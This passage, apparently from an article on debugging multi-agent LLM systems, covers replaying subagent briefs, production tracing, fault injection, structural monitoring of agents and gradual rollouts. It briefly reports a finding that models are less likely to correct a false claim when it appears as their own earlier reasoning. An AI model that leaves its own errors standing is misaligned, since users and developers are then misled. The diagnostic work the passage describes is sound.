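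The way a subagent receives its brief can also affect its behaviour. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a false claim when it came from a user, a tool or stored memory than when the same words appeared as their own earlier thought. A developer replaying a brief should therefore deliver it in the same form the lead used, rather than paste it into a chat window.

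A developer may be unable to repeat a run exactly when the model runs on a provider's servers. The developer then has to compare distributions over many replays, which can measure an average effect but can't explain a single run. Few researchers have done even this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used two LLM coders to check 41 papers on agent failures for studies that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from it. One coder found one such paper, and the other found three.

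### Tracing in production

Developers can investigate a change only if they have recorded what happened. Users of Anthropic's Research system complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not tell whether the searches, the choice of sources or the tools caused the failures. The engineers began recording full traces of the system in use, which let them find the causes and fix them systematically.

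*MAESTRO* reports that faulty multi-agent runs often finish without an error message, so a trace should show which agent sent each message and which message led to each tool call, as well as any errors. A tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records tool calls, model calls and messages between agents, and can insert faults at the same points. Developers could use it to plant a fault in a brief and check whether their traces lead them back to the fault.

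Anthropic also monitors its agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations, in order to protect users' privacy. It says this monitoring helped to diagnose root causes and discover unexpected behaviour, but does not list what it records. The records might include the number of subagents, the order of tool calls, how long each call took and whether a subagent received the same task twice.

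Monitoring of this kind could reveal that an edited lead now starts ten subagents instead of one. It would probably not reveal a brief that sends a subagent to look for a song rather than a novel, because that run can still have a normal structure. Srivastava and colleagues could trace a lost field name only because they could search the text of every message. Replay also needs the text of the briefs. A developer can use the structural record to find the kind of task on which behaviour changed, then reproduce the change with test questions that contain no private data.

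Anthropic releases updates by gradually moving traffic from the old version to the new one while keeping both running, to avoid disrupting agents in the middle of a task. If the software assigns new tasks to the two versions at random and records the version in each trace, developers can use this overlap to compare the old and new leads on similar requests over the same period. Without random assignment, a difference in behaviour could be due to different users or harder questions.
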